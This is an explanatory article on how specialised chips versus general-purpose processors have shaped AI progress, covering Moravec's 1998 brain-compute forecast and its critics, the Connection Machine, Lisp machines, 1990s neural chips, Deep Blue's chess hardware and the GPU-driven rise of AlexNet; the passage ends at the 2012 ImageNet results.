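# Specialised hardware and progress in AI and robotics

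## General-purpose and specialised computers, and Moravec's forecast of cheap intelligent machines

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out calculations. The central processing unit (CPU) of a personal computer is a general-purpose processor, which can run a spreadsheet, a game or a weather model reasonably well. It works through long lists of very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the list, and programmers can break any computation down into such instructions. A specialised processor, also called an accelerator, does a narrower range of calculations faster or with less energy. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many similar calculations at once. Engineers first made it to draw images on a screen, and it is now the main chip for artificial intelligence (AI).

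People have long argued about how much the pace of AI and robotics depends on specialised chips. In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast that computers with the power of a human brain would be cheap by the 2020s. He expected these to be general-purpose computers, but at least one of his first readers doubted that they had to be.

### From flexible chips to fixed ones

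Processors differ in how much their owners can change them after manufacture. The lower rows of the table cover neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers called weights.

| Kind of chip | What the owner can still change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | The whole program | The main processor of a PC |
| GPU | The whole program, though only work that repeats one calculation over much data runs fast | Nvidia's V100 |
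| Reprogrammable logic (FPGA) | The wiring between circuits, by loading a new configuration | Chips that Microsoft tailored to neural networks in its data centres |
| Application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) | The program and data, within one kind of task; in some chips nothing at all | Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) |
| Chip with one model wired in | Small adjustments to that model | Taalas's HC1 |

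Engineers disagree about what to call specialised chips. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Hennessy and Patterson (2019) class both GPUs and neural-network chips as "domain-specific architectures" and keep the word ASIC for chips with a single function and code that rarely changes. In *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2018) call Google's TPU an ASIC, although it is programmable. The TPU's circuits suit one kind of arithmetic, but the chip reads a network's weights from memory, so Google can run a new network on it without building a new chip.

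The Canadian start-up Taalas built the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the silicon of its HC1 chip. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's own account, Bajic puts the chip's output at 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each user, nearly ten times the best rival's rate, with a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost to build. Compressing the weights to three and six bits each makes the answers somewhat worse. Users can still set how much text the model takes into account and add small trained corrections, but according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator...* (2026), the chip works only with the model built into it.

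Proposed designs go further. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a processor that stores a model's weights in the routing of its metal wires, and calculates that it would be 1,047 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 GPU. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) traces the idea of hardwired networks back to the 1980s and proposes materials whose physical behaviour would do most of the calculation.

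### Where the gains come from

A CPU uses much of its energy to be general-purpose. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that adding two 32-bit whole numbers takes about 0.06 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in a chip of one generation. An "add" instruction on a phone-class CPU of the same generation takes over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much. The CPU uses the extra energy to fetch and decode the instruction, order it among others and predict which instructions will come next. A circuit that does the same operation at every tick of the clock doesn't need these steps.

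Leaving out the overhead also makes each calculating unit small, so thousands can fit on a chip and run in parallel. Dally and colleagues give the example of Darwin, their accelerator for comparing gene sequences. One step of the comparison takes an Intel CPU about 37 clock cycles and 81,000 picojoules. Darwin's circuit uses older, larger transistors but does the step in one cycle for 3.1 picojoules. Darwin has 4,096 such circuits, which are in use nearly all the time. Multiplying the gain per step by the gain from running the circuits in parallel gives a speed-up of about 150,000 times.

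Figures of that size apply to one inner loop, though, and users care about the whole program. Existing genome software spent most of its time on an earlier filtering stage, which is limited by the speed of main memory. Moving that software onto special hardware unchanged would have made it only four or five times faster. The designers instead rewrote the method to do far less filtering and 560 times more of the comparison that their chip sped up, which raised the gain to more than 200 times.

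Memory is the usual obstacle. Hennessy and Patterson note that reading a block from even a small on-chip memory uses about 200 times as much energy as a 32-bit addition, and reading from memory outside the chip uses far more. A CPU has no advance list of the data a program will need, so it keeps recently used data in caches, layers of fast nearby memory that often use about half of the processor's energy. In a neural network, the order of the calculations is known in advance, so the programmer can move each block of numbers into local memory just before the chip needs it and use it many times there, which reduces how often the chip has to access main memory.

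Lower precision also helps. CPUs usually work with 32- or 64-bit numbers, while a trained neural network often runs well on 4, 8 or 16 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, and each read from memory fetches more of them. The first TPU combined all these techniques. It had a grid of 256 by 256 units that each multiplied and added 8-bit numbers every clock cycle. Together, the units did about a hundred times as much of this arithmetic as a single CPU core could sustain. On six of Google's common tasks, the TPU ran 29 times as fast as a CPU and did more than 80 times as much work for the same energy.

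More flexible chips can use these techniques too. Nvidia gave its V100 GPU a single instruction that multiplies two small matrices (grids of numbers) and adds the result to a third, 128 arithmetic operations in all. Dally and colleagues estimate that 77% of the energy then goes into the arithmetic, so a dedicated chip (an ASIC) could save at most 23% on that operation. An ASIC might save more energy by moving data more efficiently, and it could leave out the parts of the GPU that would go unused. But for the core arithmetic of neural networks, most of the efficiency gain comes from moving from a CPU to a GPU, and moving on to an ASIC adds rather little.

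### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

For decades few buyers needed specialised hardware, because CPUs improved so quickly. Two trends drove this improvement. In what became known as Moore's law, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) in a given area would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Robert Dennard of IBM added in 1974 that smaller transistors would also need less power, in proportion to their area, so a chip of the same size with twice as many transistors would run no hotter.

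The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Under Dennard scaling, when every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4, C and V also fall by a factor of 1.4, and f rises by the same factor. Each transistor then uses half the power, but twice as many fit into each square millimetre, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

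By the mid-2000s designers could not lower the voltage much further, because a transistor that switches at a lower voltage also leaks more current when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the switching threshold comes down. With the voltage constant, the same shrink leaves the power of each transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre. *intro to DSAs*, a set of lecture slides from Computer System Design Lab, dates the end of the CPU's long dominance to about that time. Hennessy and Patterson date the marked slowdown of Dennard scaling to 2007 and its practical end to 2012. Moore's law lasted longer but also slowed, and by 2018 chips held about one fifteenth of the transistors that the 1975 version predicted. Manufacturers could still add transistors, but could no longer run all of them at full speed without overheating the chip, which made the waste in general-purpose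 designs much harder to ignore.

### Moravec's 100 million MIPS

When Moravec (1998) made his forecast in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, both regularities still held and computers were improving faster than ever. He started from the claim that AI improves as quickly as its researchers get faster machines. To forecast a date, he needed an estimate of the brain's computing power, a price at which machines of that power would matter, and a trend to extrapolate.

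For the brain he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and because robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina. Each reports whether there is an edge or some movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own field that a program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. So:

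1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1,000 million instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS, in the unit he used throughout. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is by his estimate about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the two gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. The ratio is a loose one. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a retina at the top of that range would make the brain only 30,000 times larger.

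For this figure, Moravec had in mind very efficient programs that produce the same results as groups of about a thousand neurons, as a vision program does for the retina. He thought that simulating the brain cell by cell would probably take more computing power, since the figure comes to only about 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, one thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He may have been right, but nobody had measured that fraction, and one thirtieth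 is simply the value that makes the two figures agree. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the evidence from the retina.

### Why the price had to be $1,000

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within about a decade. He expected intelligent machines to come later, because such supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed mostly for physical simulations that nothing else could handle. Using one to imitate a single person would be wasteful when millions of real people were available for hire. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he thought would happen when the "brain" cost about $1,000.

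A reader, David Villa, objected that $20 million would be well spent just to prove that such a machine was possible, and that a little more might buy one able to design its own cheaper successors. Moravec answered that the project would really cost hundreds of millions, that too few people believed in the payoff, and that waiting was better value, because computing power rose only in proportion to spending but was then growing exponentially with time. In a simple example, he assumed that the cost of computing halves every year. Researchers with machines costing $10 million a year then have enough power for human-level AI in year 14, and researchers with ordinary workstations have it in year 20. The $1,000 condition is therefore about when intelligent machines become common, and by his own estimate a rich enough buyer could have the hardware several years sooner.

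In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, Moravec (1998) wrote that computing power at a given cost had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. He put the machines that then ran individual AI programs at about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end around 2016 if each took a year, around 2024 at 18 months, and around 2033 at two years. Moravec expected to reach that level in the 2020s at the current pace, saw no sign of a slowdown, and thought progress might even speed up. He acknowledged that some engineers expected the growth to end soon, partly because of rising heat. But engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, just before progress sped up, and he trusted the industry to find a way round again. Heat did eventually become an obstacle,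 as Dennard scaling slowed markedly in 2007 and was practically over by 2012.

### Sandberg's objections

The journal published readers' responses along with Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether a lack of computing power was what held AI back. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, challenged Moravec's estimate.

Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. It is highly optimised and repetitive, and has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. Because the tissues differ so much, he also thought it wrong to scale by volume and proposed counting neurons instead. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina has 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg concluded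 that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies the opposite. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, which would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large.

Sandberg's other estimate is a hundred times Moravec's figure. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly a hundred cells each and treated each column as one unit of thought. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second on each link, the cortex handles 10¹⁶ signals per second, which is 10¹⁰ MIPS at one instruction per signal. Sandberg thought one instruction per signal reasonable "on dedicated hardware". An ordinary processor would presumably need several, so even this higher estimate assumes a specialised machine.

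Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the brain by volume. He argued that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one twice the size, so evolution should have packed as much useful computation as possible into each unit of volume, however many cells that took. He granted that the retina might be untypical, but could not say whether this made his figure for the brain too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution had made the retina unusually dense in computation because vision matters so much and the retina has to be so thin. It would be too low if the need for transparency had limited the retina's computation. He flatly rejected counting signals, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

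Moravec's argument on that last point is stronger, at least for his purpose. A robot has to do what the brain does but need not copy its internal signals, and counting those signals is a poor guide to how many instructions a good program would need. But his method rests on a single piece of tissue, and he had no second one to test it on. The estimates in the exchange range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. Even at the late-1990s pace of about one doubling a year, that range changes the forecast date by about 13 years.

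All these dates also depend on the type of computer used. Moravec wrote that a universal machine may need ten or more times the resources of one built for the task. He thought this worthwhile in research, where the task keeps changing and a specialised machine has to be replaced when it does. The gap was much wider in his own chess example, since Deep Blue played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS with about 1,000 MIPS of general-purpose power. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect at the company Netrix, pointed out in the *Peer Commentary* that the forecast assumes the cheap machine "must be a general-purpose computer". He thought the history of computing mostly supported this assumption, but was not convinced that it would always hold.

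## The view that general-purpose computers overtake specialised ones

Moravec's doubts about specialised machines came from experience. Hanson had asked whether AI researchers could have progressed faster by pooling their money for bigger computers. Moravec replied that the field had never been able to afford a serious supercomputer, so robotics programmes had spent decades trying to build their own cheap ones for particular jobs such as vision. He said it always took about five years to get the hardware and the compilers (programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions) working well enough for vision research, and by then a general-purpose computer gave the same power for less money.

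Moravec did not deny that a special circuit is faster than an ordinary one of the same date, but he argued that its advantage can disappear during development. A team building a vision machine fixes its design early, then spends years debugging boards and writing compilers while ordinary computers improve. At the growth rates he reported, ordinary computers improved by a factor of about 10 over five years in the 1980s, and would improve by a factor of 32 over five years at the late-1990s pace. A machine designed in 1982 to offer ten times a workstation's value would therefore only equal a workstation by the time it worked in 1987, and the team would have spent those five years on hardware instead of vision.

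Even Clemmensen agreed that specialised hardware had generally been more trouble than it was worth. Still, the five-year figure is one man's rule of thumb, given from memory, and the only machines he named were two models of the Connection Machine.

### The Connection Machine

The Connection Machine was a parallel supercomputer made by Thinking Machines. Its second model, the CM-2, linked tiny processors in a grid. A few AI laboratories, including SRI in California, received versions with 4,096 processors.

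A grid of processors suits some calculations very well. In a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that all change in step according to a simple rule, each cell's next state depends only on its neighbours, so each processor can handle one patch of the pattern and exchange numbers only with adjacent processors. Finite-element calculations, in which engineers divide an object into small pieces that push and pull on the adjoining pieces, work similarly. Moravec found the CM-2 very good at both.

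His own program was less tidy. It built a map of a robot's surroundings, divided into cells, from the robot's sensor readings. Each reading gave evidence about the cells along one line of sight, for instance that the way was clear up to a certain distance, where something solid stood. The calculation used two grids, which the program repeatedly had to line up in new positions. This is easy on an ordinary computer, because one processor can reach every cell of both grids in the same memory. On the CM-2 the cells were spread over thousands of processors, so each new alignment meant sending numbers over the slow links between them.

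Moravec spent part of a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines trying to fit the program onto 4,096 processors. He tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or roughly 10,000 instructions per second from each processor. His desktop computer, a Sun Sparc-2, ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same work. They were also cheaper, easier to program and always available. He wrote that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use.

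The next model, the CM-5, replaced the tiny processors with ordinary Sparc chips, connected through a more flexible, tree-shaped network. Moravec thought it would have been more useful, but the smallest one cost a few million dollars, and a laboratory could get a similar effect by running one program on all the workstations it already owned. He had done this over holidays, with a few dozen machines at a time. This method was unsuitable for controlling a robot, however, because colleagues complained when their computers slowed down.

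This case supports Moravec's view only in part. The workstation had caught up, but the CM-2 did badly mainly because his program spent its time on communication, which was the machine's weak point. The Connection Machine was competitive on work that suited it better. *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991), a set of slides for a rival product, lists it as training a neural network at 40 million connection updates (adjustments to single weights) per second, nearly six times the figure for a Cray 2 supercomputer.

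### Lisp machines

Lisp was the favourite programming language of American AI researchers in the 1970s, but it ran poorly on the computers they had. Weinreb writes in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that fifteen members of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shared a machine with a one-megahertz processor and about two megabytes of memory. A group there set out to build a single-user computer with an instruction set designed for Lisp. A technical summary from Symbolics, the best-known maker of these machines, dates the start of software development to 1975, the first working model to 1976 and an improved one to 1978. Weinreb co-founded Symbolics in 1980.

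Customers who wrote software on the machines loved them, and revenue rose steadily through 1986, but sales fell from 1987 on. The machines still did better than Moravec's rule predicts. The company was founded about five years after the project started, which fits the rule, but the machines then sold well for several more years.

Weinreb attributes the fall of Symbolics mostly to changes outside the company. Sun and Apollo began to sell workstations, which also gave each user a whole computer. Programmers found new ways to run Lisp on conventional processors, with results not quite as good as on a Symbolics machine but good enough for most purposes. The workstation makers could buy processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM that kept getting faster and cheaper, while Symbolics had to design its own. The workstation makers also shared the Unix operating system, so programs could be moved between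 their machines and no maker had to write all its software alone.

A lack of software did the most damage to the market Symbolics needed for growth. The company had hoped that other companies would write applications for its machines and sell the two together. Only ICAD did, with a system for computer-aided design. Other software companies had customers who wanted to run several programs on the same computer, and most of those programs did not run on a Symbolics. The company later put its processor on a plug-in board for the Apple Macintosh, then gave up its own processor for a fast one from the computer maker DEC. Weinreb calls these efforts "too little, too late".

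He also blames bad management, weak marketing, long leases on offices the company turned out not to need, cuts in military research funding and a general loss of faith in AI around 1988. With so many causes, nobody can say how much of the failure was due to the hardware. But Lisp Machines Inc., the other company to come out of the MIT project, went bankrupt in 1987, and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp computers in 1991, so one firm's mistakes are not the whole explanation. The workstations did not have to be better for Lisp work to overtake Lisp machines. Some twenty years later, Weinreb was writing a large Lisp program on ordinary computers and wished he had a Lisp machine again.

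### Neural-network chips

When interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, many engineers assumed that the networks would need specialised chips. A Bell Labs article, *Hardware Implementations of Neural Network Models* (1989), argued that special-purpose hardware "must be built" because networks simulated on standard computers were far too slow for most uses.

Intel announced one such chip, the ETANN, in the same year. It had 64 artificial neurons and 10,240 connections, and it calculated with analogue voltages and currents instead of digital numbers. Hammerstrom's *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures* gives its speed as more than two billion connections per second, but its answers shifted with temperature and supply voltage. It also had few uses. The Computer History Museum mentions an attempt to build a missile seeker around it, and quotes a columnist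 of the time: "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." Intel replaced it with a digital chip, the Ni1000, which did not last either.

The best-documented case is CNAPS, a digital chip that Hammerstrom designed with colleagues at the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions. It used 64 small processors, each with four kilobytes of memory, which all carried out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. The designers used short whole-number formats to keep each processor small. They built 80 processors on every chip and switched off the faulty ones, which roughly doubled the performance for the price. One chip could do 1.2 billion multiply-and-add steps per second, which Hammerstrom puts at about 1,000 times the speed of the fastest workstation of the day. Hammerstrom and Tahara's slides list a training speed of 1,067 million connection updates per second for four chips,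 about 150 times the Cray 2's.

Tech Monitor reported that the chip's manufacturer went out of business shortly before the launch, but the first system still shipped in December 1991. A board that sped up the image editor Photoshop helped sales reach a modest level. Two years after the launch, Adaptive Solutions released a smaller model, which cut the entry price from $55,000 to $35,000. Tech Monitor noted that the company was now selling it as a parallel computer because neural networks had gone out of fashion. To get more software for the chip, the company bought a stake in the French firm Mimetics, which agreed to convert its character-recognition program. According to Tech Monitor, however, CNAPS was still "in great need of applications".

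By 1996 desktop processors were much faster, and Intel was about to add MMX, instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. Hammerstrom recalls that customers then stopped buying CNAPS. In September 1996 Henry reported to the company's military sponsors, in *High Performance Hardware and Software for Pattern Recognition and Image Processing*, that a library of ready-made functions for image processing and neural networks was in its final tests. The library would let programmers use the chip from C, a standard programming language. By then the chip had been on sale for nearly five years. It had shipped with working software, but the hardware supported C poorly because the company had wanted a design simple enough for two engineers to complete in a year.

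The usual explanation is that ordinary processors, Hammerstrom's "silicon steam roller", caught up with the specialised chips. His figures don't quite support this. He writes that desktop chips were doubling in performance every 18 to 24 months in the mid-1990s, which is a factor of between 6 and 10 over five years. Over that period, a 1,000-fold lead should have shrunk to roughly 100 to 180 times, not disappeared.

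Most of the missing factor probably lies in the rest of the program. Amdahl's law gives the gain for a whole program when a chip speeds up only part of it:

speed-up of the whole program = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that the chip can take over, and s is how many times faster it does that share. In Hammerstrom's example, a neural chip takes over 20% of a speech recogniser's work and does it 1,000 times faster. The whole program then runs only 1.25 times as fast, a gain that desktop computers of the period would have matched in six to eight months. A more flexible chip that does 80% of the work 20 times faster makes the program more than four times as fast. CNAPS was more flexible than most of its rivals for this reason, but it moved data in and out slowly, which limited its gain even in Photoshop. The networks of the time were also small, and existing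 methods did not work well on larger ones, so an ordinary computer was fast enough for many users.

### Why ordinary computers kept catching up

The first reason is financial. A processor is expensive to design but cheap to copy, so a company that sells millions can spread the design cost across them and still pay for the next design. Rückert and Merényi (2012) recall in *Parallel Neural Hardware* that design teams without their own factory could use only manufacturing processes one or two generations older than those of the big semiconductor firms, and could not match their mass-production prices. At about two years per generation, a specialised chip was already two to four years behind when its design began. Higher sales of general-purpose chips then paid for faster ones, which attracted more buyers.

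Software builds up on the common machine in the same way. Each new Unix program made a Sun workstation more useful at no cost to Sun, whereas Symbolics and Adaptive Solutions had to write programs themselves or persuade others to. Accumulated software can also protect a specialised chip once it is well established. Digital signal processors, which handle sound and radio signals, competed with desktop processors in the 1990s, as CNAPS did. Hammerstrom thinks they survived mainly because so much software already existed for them and because they used very little power.

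A rare machine also takes up its users' time. Moravec complained that the CM-2 was limited, expensive, only sometimes available and odd to program. Speed ratings don't measure these drawbacks, but a researcher who spends months rearranging a program to suit a machine needs a large gain to justify the work. Moravec's gain was a factor of two. He thought supercomputers had the same drawback, because so few people used them that their software and reliability lagged behind those of standard machines.

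### Modems and the "wheel of reincarnation"

Later in the exchange Hanson had opened, Moravec conceded that special hardware was sometimes worthwhile. His two strong examples, both from outside AI, were graphics hardware and the signal processors in modems, the devices that let computers send data over a telephone line. But he added that even this advantage might not last. Motorola was leaving the hardware modem business because a computer running at several hundred MIPS (million instructions per second) could do the same job in software using little of its capacity.

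Clemmensen agreed about telephone modems but saw them as half of a cycle. He argued that once the main processor can easily handle a task, hardware designers move on to a harder one. ADSL, which sends data over telephone lines at much higher speeds, needed special hardware in 1998, and so did fast office networks. Motorola was already selling newer chips for that kind of work.

Engineers had noticed a similar cycle thirty years before. In *On the design of display processors*, Myer and Sutherland (1968) described how the circuit that drives a computer's screen gains useful features until it becomes a small computer itself. The designer can then go back to the original simple circuit and repeat the process, adding another general-purpose computer each time. The *wheel of reincarnation* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, also describes the reverse step, in which someone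 notices that two unequal processors are inefficient and moves the special function back into the CPU. The entry lists several such cycles in graphics, and at least one or two in communications and in floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions).

The cycle is compatible with Moravec's forecast, because his target is fixed. If 100 million MIPS is enough for a human-level machine, general-purpose computers that keep improving will reach it, just as they became able to do the work of telephone modems. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected ordinary computers to pass even Deep Blue's specialised strength in the coming decades and to match people at more common skills as they did so. In Clemmensen's examples, specialised hardware handled each task first and the CPU took it over some years later. If AI follows the same course, a forecast based on general-purpose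 computers gives a later date than one based on specialised hardware.

General-purpose processors also absorbed specialised hardware, which makes the two kinds of computer harder to compare. Intel's MMX added specialised instructions for parallel arithmetic to a general-purpose processor, and chip makers had earlier built in floating-point hardware that used to require a separate chip. Some of the progress that let ordinary computers overtake specialised ones therefore came from specialised hardware inside their own processors.

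### Whether the failures are a fair sample

These stories come from people who took part in them and were explaining why something failed. Graphics chips and signal processors sold throughout the same years and needed no such explanation. Even the neural hardware of the period had one clear success. Hammerstrom notes that Synaptics used analogue neural circuits in the first laptop touch pads.

Lisp machines and neural chips are not independent cases either. Both depended on a style of AI that fell out of favour while the hardware was on sale, so both would probably have struggled even if desktop processors had not improved. The machines also all came out between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, when general-purpose computers were improving at an exceptional and rising rate. That pace did not continue after Dennard scaling ended. If ordinary processors improve by 20% a year, a five-year delay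 reduces a specialised design's advantage by a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 or more before. Moravec's observation about delay could still be correct, but delay would make far fewer specialised chips uncompetitive.

In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Reetuparna Das of the University of Michigan points out that neural chips of the 1990s already had grids of simple arithmetic units and adjustable precision, as current AI chips do. Siemens's SYNAPSE-1 multiplied matrices in blocks of four by four, so it could use each number four times after fetching it once, much as Nvidia's V100 does with its matrix instruction. SYNAPSE-1 still lost to ordinary microprocessors and signal processors. Das adds that similar circuits now have a market because many networks are much larger than those of the 1990s and CPUs no longer improve as they did then.

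A specialised chip that sells in the millions can also have plentiful software and familiar tools. In 2012, Rückert and Merényi declared that the time was right for parallel neural hardware, and they focused mostly on off-the-shelf devices, including the GPU. The GPU already had its own programming tools, and demand for better computer graphics was paying for its development.

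## The view that specialised processors decide what machines can do

Moravec had used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In the exchange that Hanson had opened, Dan Clemmensen used it to challenge Moravec's forecast. Deep Blue was partly specialised, and he argued that if specialised hardware reached champion level first in chess, it might do so in other tasks. Cheap human-level machines might then arrive before general-purpose ones became cheap.

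### How Deep Blue divided the work

A chess program tries each legal move, each reply to it and so on to a limited depth, then scores the positions it reaches. It works back from the scores, assuming that both players choose their best moves. Each move by one player is called a ply, and searching four plies deeper multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand.

Deep Blue ran on a general-purpose parallel computer with 30 IBM processors, each of which controlled 16 chess chips. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, describes a twelve-ply search in three stages. One processor searched the first four plies. This produced about a thousand times as many positions, which all 30 processors divided among themselves and searched four plies deeper. The chess chips searched the last four plies and scored the results. Software on the ordinary processors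 handled under 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth. The programmers could therefore use software for complicated decisions, such as when to follow a forced sequence of moves to 40 plies, without slowing the machine down.

Each chip contained a grid of 64 circuits, one for every square of the board. To find a capture, each piece of the side to move sent signals along its lines of attack. The grid picked out the most valuable piece under attack, and a second round of signals found the least valuable piece that could take it. A program that worked out every capture to use just one would waste most of its time, but the circuits worked them all out at once. A chip took about ten clock cycles per position. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for the same work, which at 200 million positions per second comes to 8 million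 MIPS. Moravec's figure of about 3 million MIPS is lower because he assumed only 16,000 instructions per position.

Both figures are estimates of the computation needed to copy the chips' work in software, which a programmer with an ordinary PC would not do. In early 1997 a hardware bug limited a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed. It then searched about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC, so at full speed it was 7 to 14 times as fast as the PC. By instruction count, it should have been several hundred times as fast or more. The gap was smaller because the PC program did much less work on each position. This also made it play worse, and the slowed chip won all ten games against two leading commercial programs.

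The full machine ran as fast as 80 to 100 fully working chips, so it searched roughly a thousand times as many positions per second as a PC. Hsu's slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* trace the project to a student's work in 1985, with the design of the new chip fully under way from 1992, a first version in 1995 and the winning version in 1997. Those five years from design to victory are the delay that Moravec complained of. But even if PCs doubled in speed every year, as he believed, they would have needed ten years to make up a thousandfold lead.

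Speed alone was not enough to beat Kasparov in the first match, in 1996. He was level with the machine after four games, worked out its weaknesses and easily won the last two. For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed, and Hsu built more of it into the revised chip. The chip could only play chess, but Hsu made the weight of each feature of a position adjustable from software, and the team changed those weights between games.

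### Clemmensen's reprogrammable machine

Clemmensen wanted the speed of Deep Blue's chips without the restriction to chess. He proposed using reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) from makers such as Xilinx and Altera, and guessed that a $20 Altera part could hold one chess evaluator. He thought Deep Blue had 256 evaluators (the 1997 machine had 480), so he estimated that matching its capability would add less than $6,000 to the price of a high-end desktop computer. An ordinary program would run on the desktop's processor and call each evaluator as if it were a single, very powerful instruction. The owner could reprogram all the evaluators for another task or give each a different one.

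Clemmensen also answered Moravec's point about specialised hardware being overtaken. Many commercial products used these parts, so he expected them to improve about as quickly as ordinary processors. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and that the AI itself was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

Clemmensen's price of $20 a part was probably far too low. By Hsu's count, three of the main parts of the chess chip contained nearly 140,000 logic gates, not counting memories, and Hsu had to split the scoring circuits into a fast and a slow section to fit everything onto one custom chip. Reprogrammable logic needs extra circuitry for its changeable wiring, so a $20 part is unlikely to have held the design. Three million MIPS was also only a thirtieth of the 100 million that Moravec estimated for the brain. Even at Clemmensen's price, reaching that figure would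 have taken about 8,500 parts costing about $170,000, assuming that every other mental task suits such circuits as well as chess does. Chess has 64 squares and fixed rules, but nobody in 1998 could say which operations a human-level program would repeat millions of times, so nobody could have designed circuits for them.

Moravec looked forward to seeing what programmable logic would do for AI. Deep Blue's chess chips already had a connection for an external reprogrammable chip, which could have recognised new features of a position and adjusted the chess chip's behaviour. The team did not use this connection in the 1997 match.

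The general plan was sound, though. Researchers later added graphics processors, which are mass-produced parallel chips, to desktop computers and called on them from ordinary programs.

### Graphics processors and AlexNet

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) compare a typical CPU with a typical GPU. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed, but the GPU does about a hundred times as many calculations per cycle, or roughly 33 times as many per second. It can also move five to ten times as much data to and from memory, but each piece takes at least six times as many cycles to arrive. The GPU is therefore much faster than a CPU when a program repeats one predictable calculation over a lot of data, and slower when each step depends on the result of the last.

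Neural networks suit parallel processors well. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and most of these multiplications can happen at the same time. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Nvidia's CUDA system let programmers use its GPUs for such work without treating it as graphics. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, adapted convolutional networks to CUDA because ordinary CPUs were too slow to train them on large sets of detailed images.

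Researchers could also get the computing power by using many machines. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls this "scaling out", in contrast to "scaling up" with GPUs. Google scaled out in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, where Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections in three days, but they used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, and few university laboratories had that many machines to spare.

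The GPU approach won a public contest in the same year. In the ImageNet challenge, programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and an error was counted only if none of them matched the label. According to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a convolutional network from the University of Toronto cut it to 16.4%. The runner-up used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

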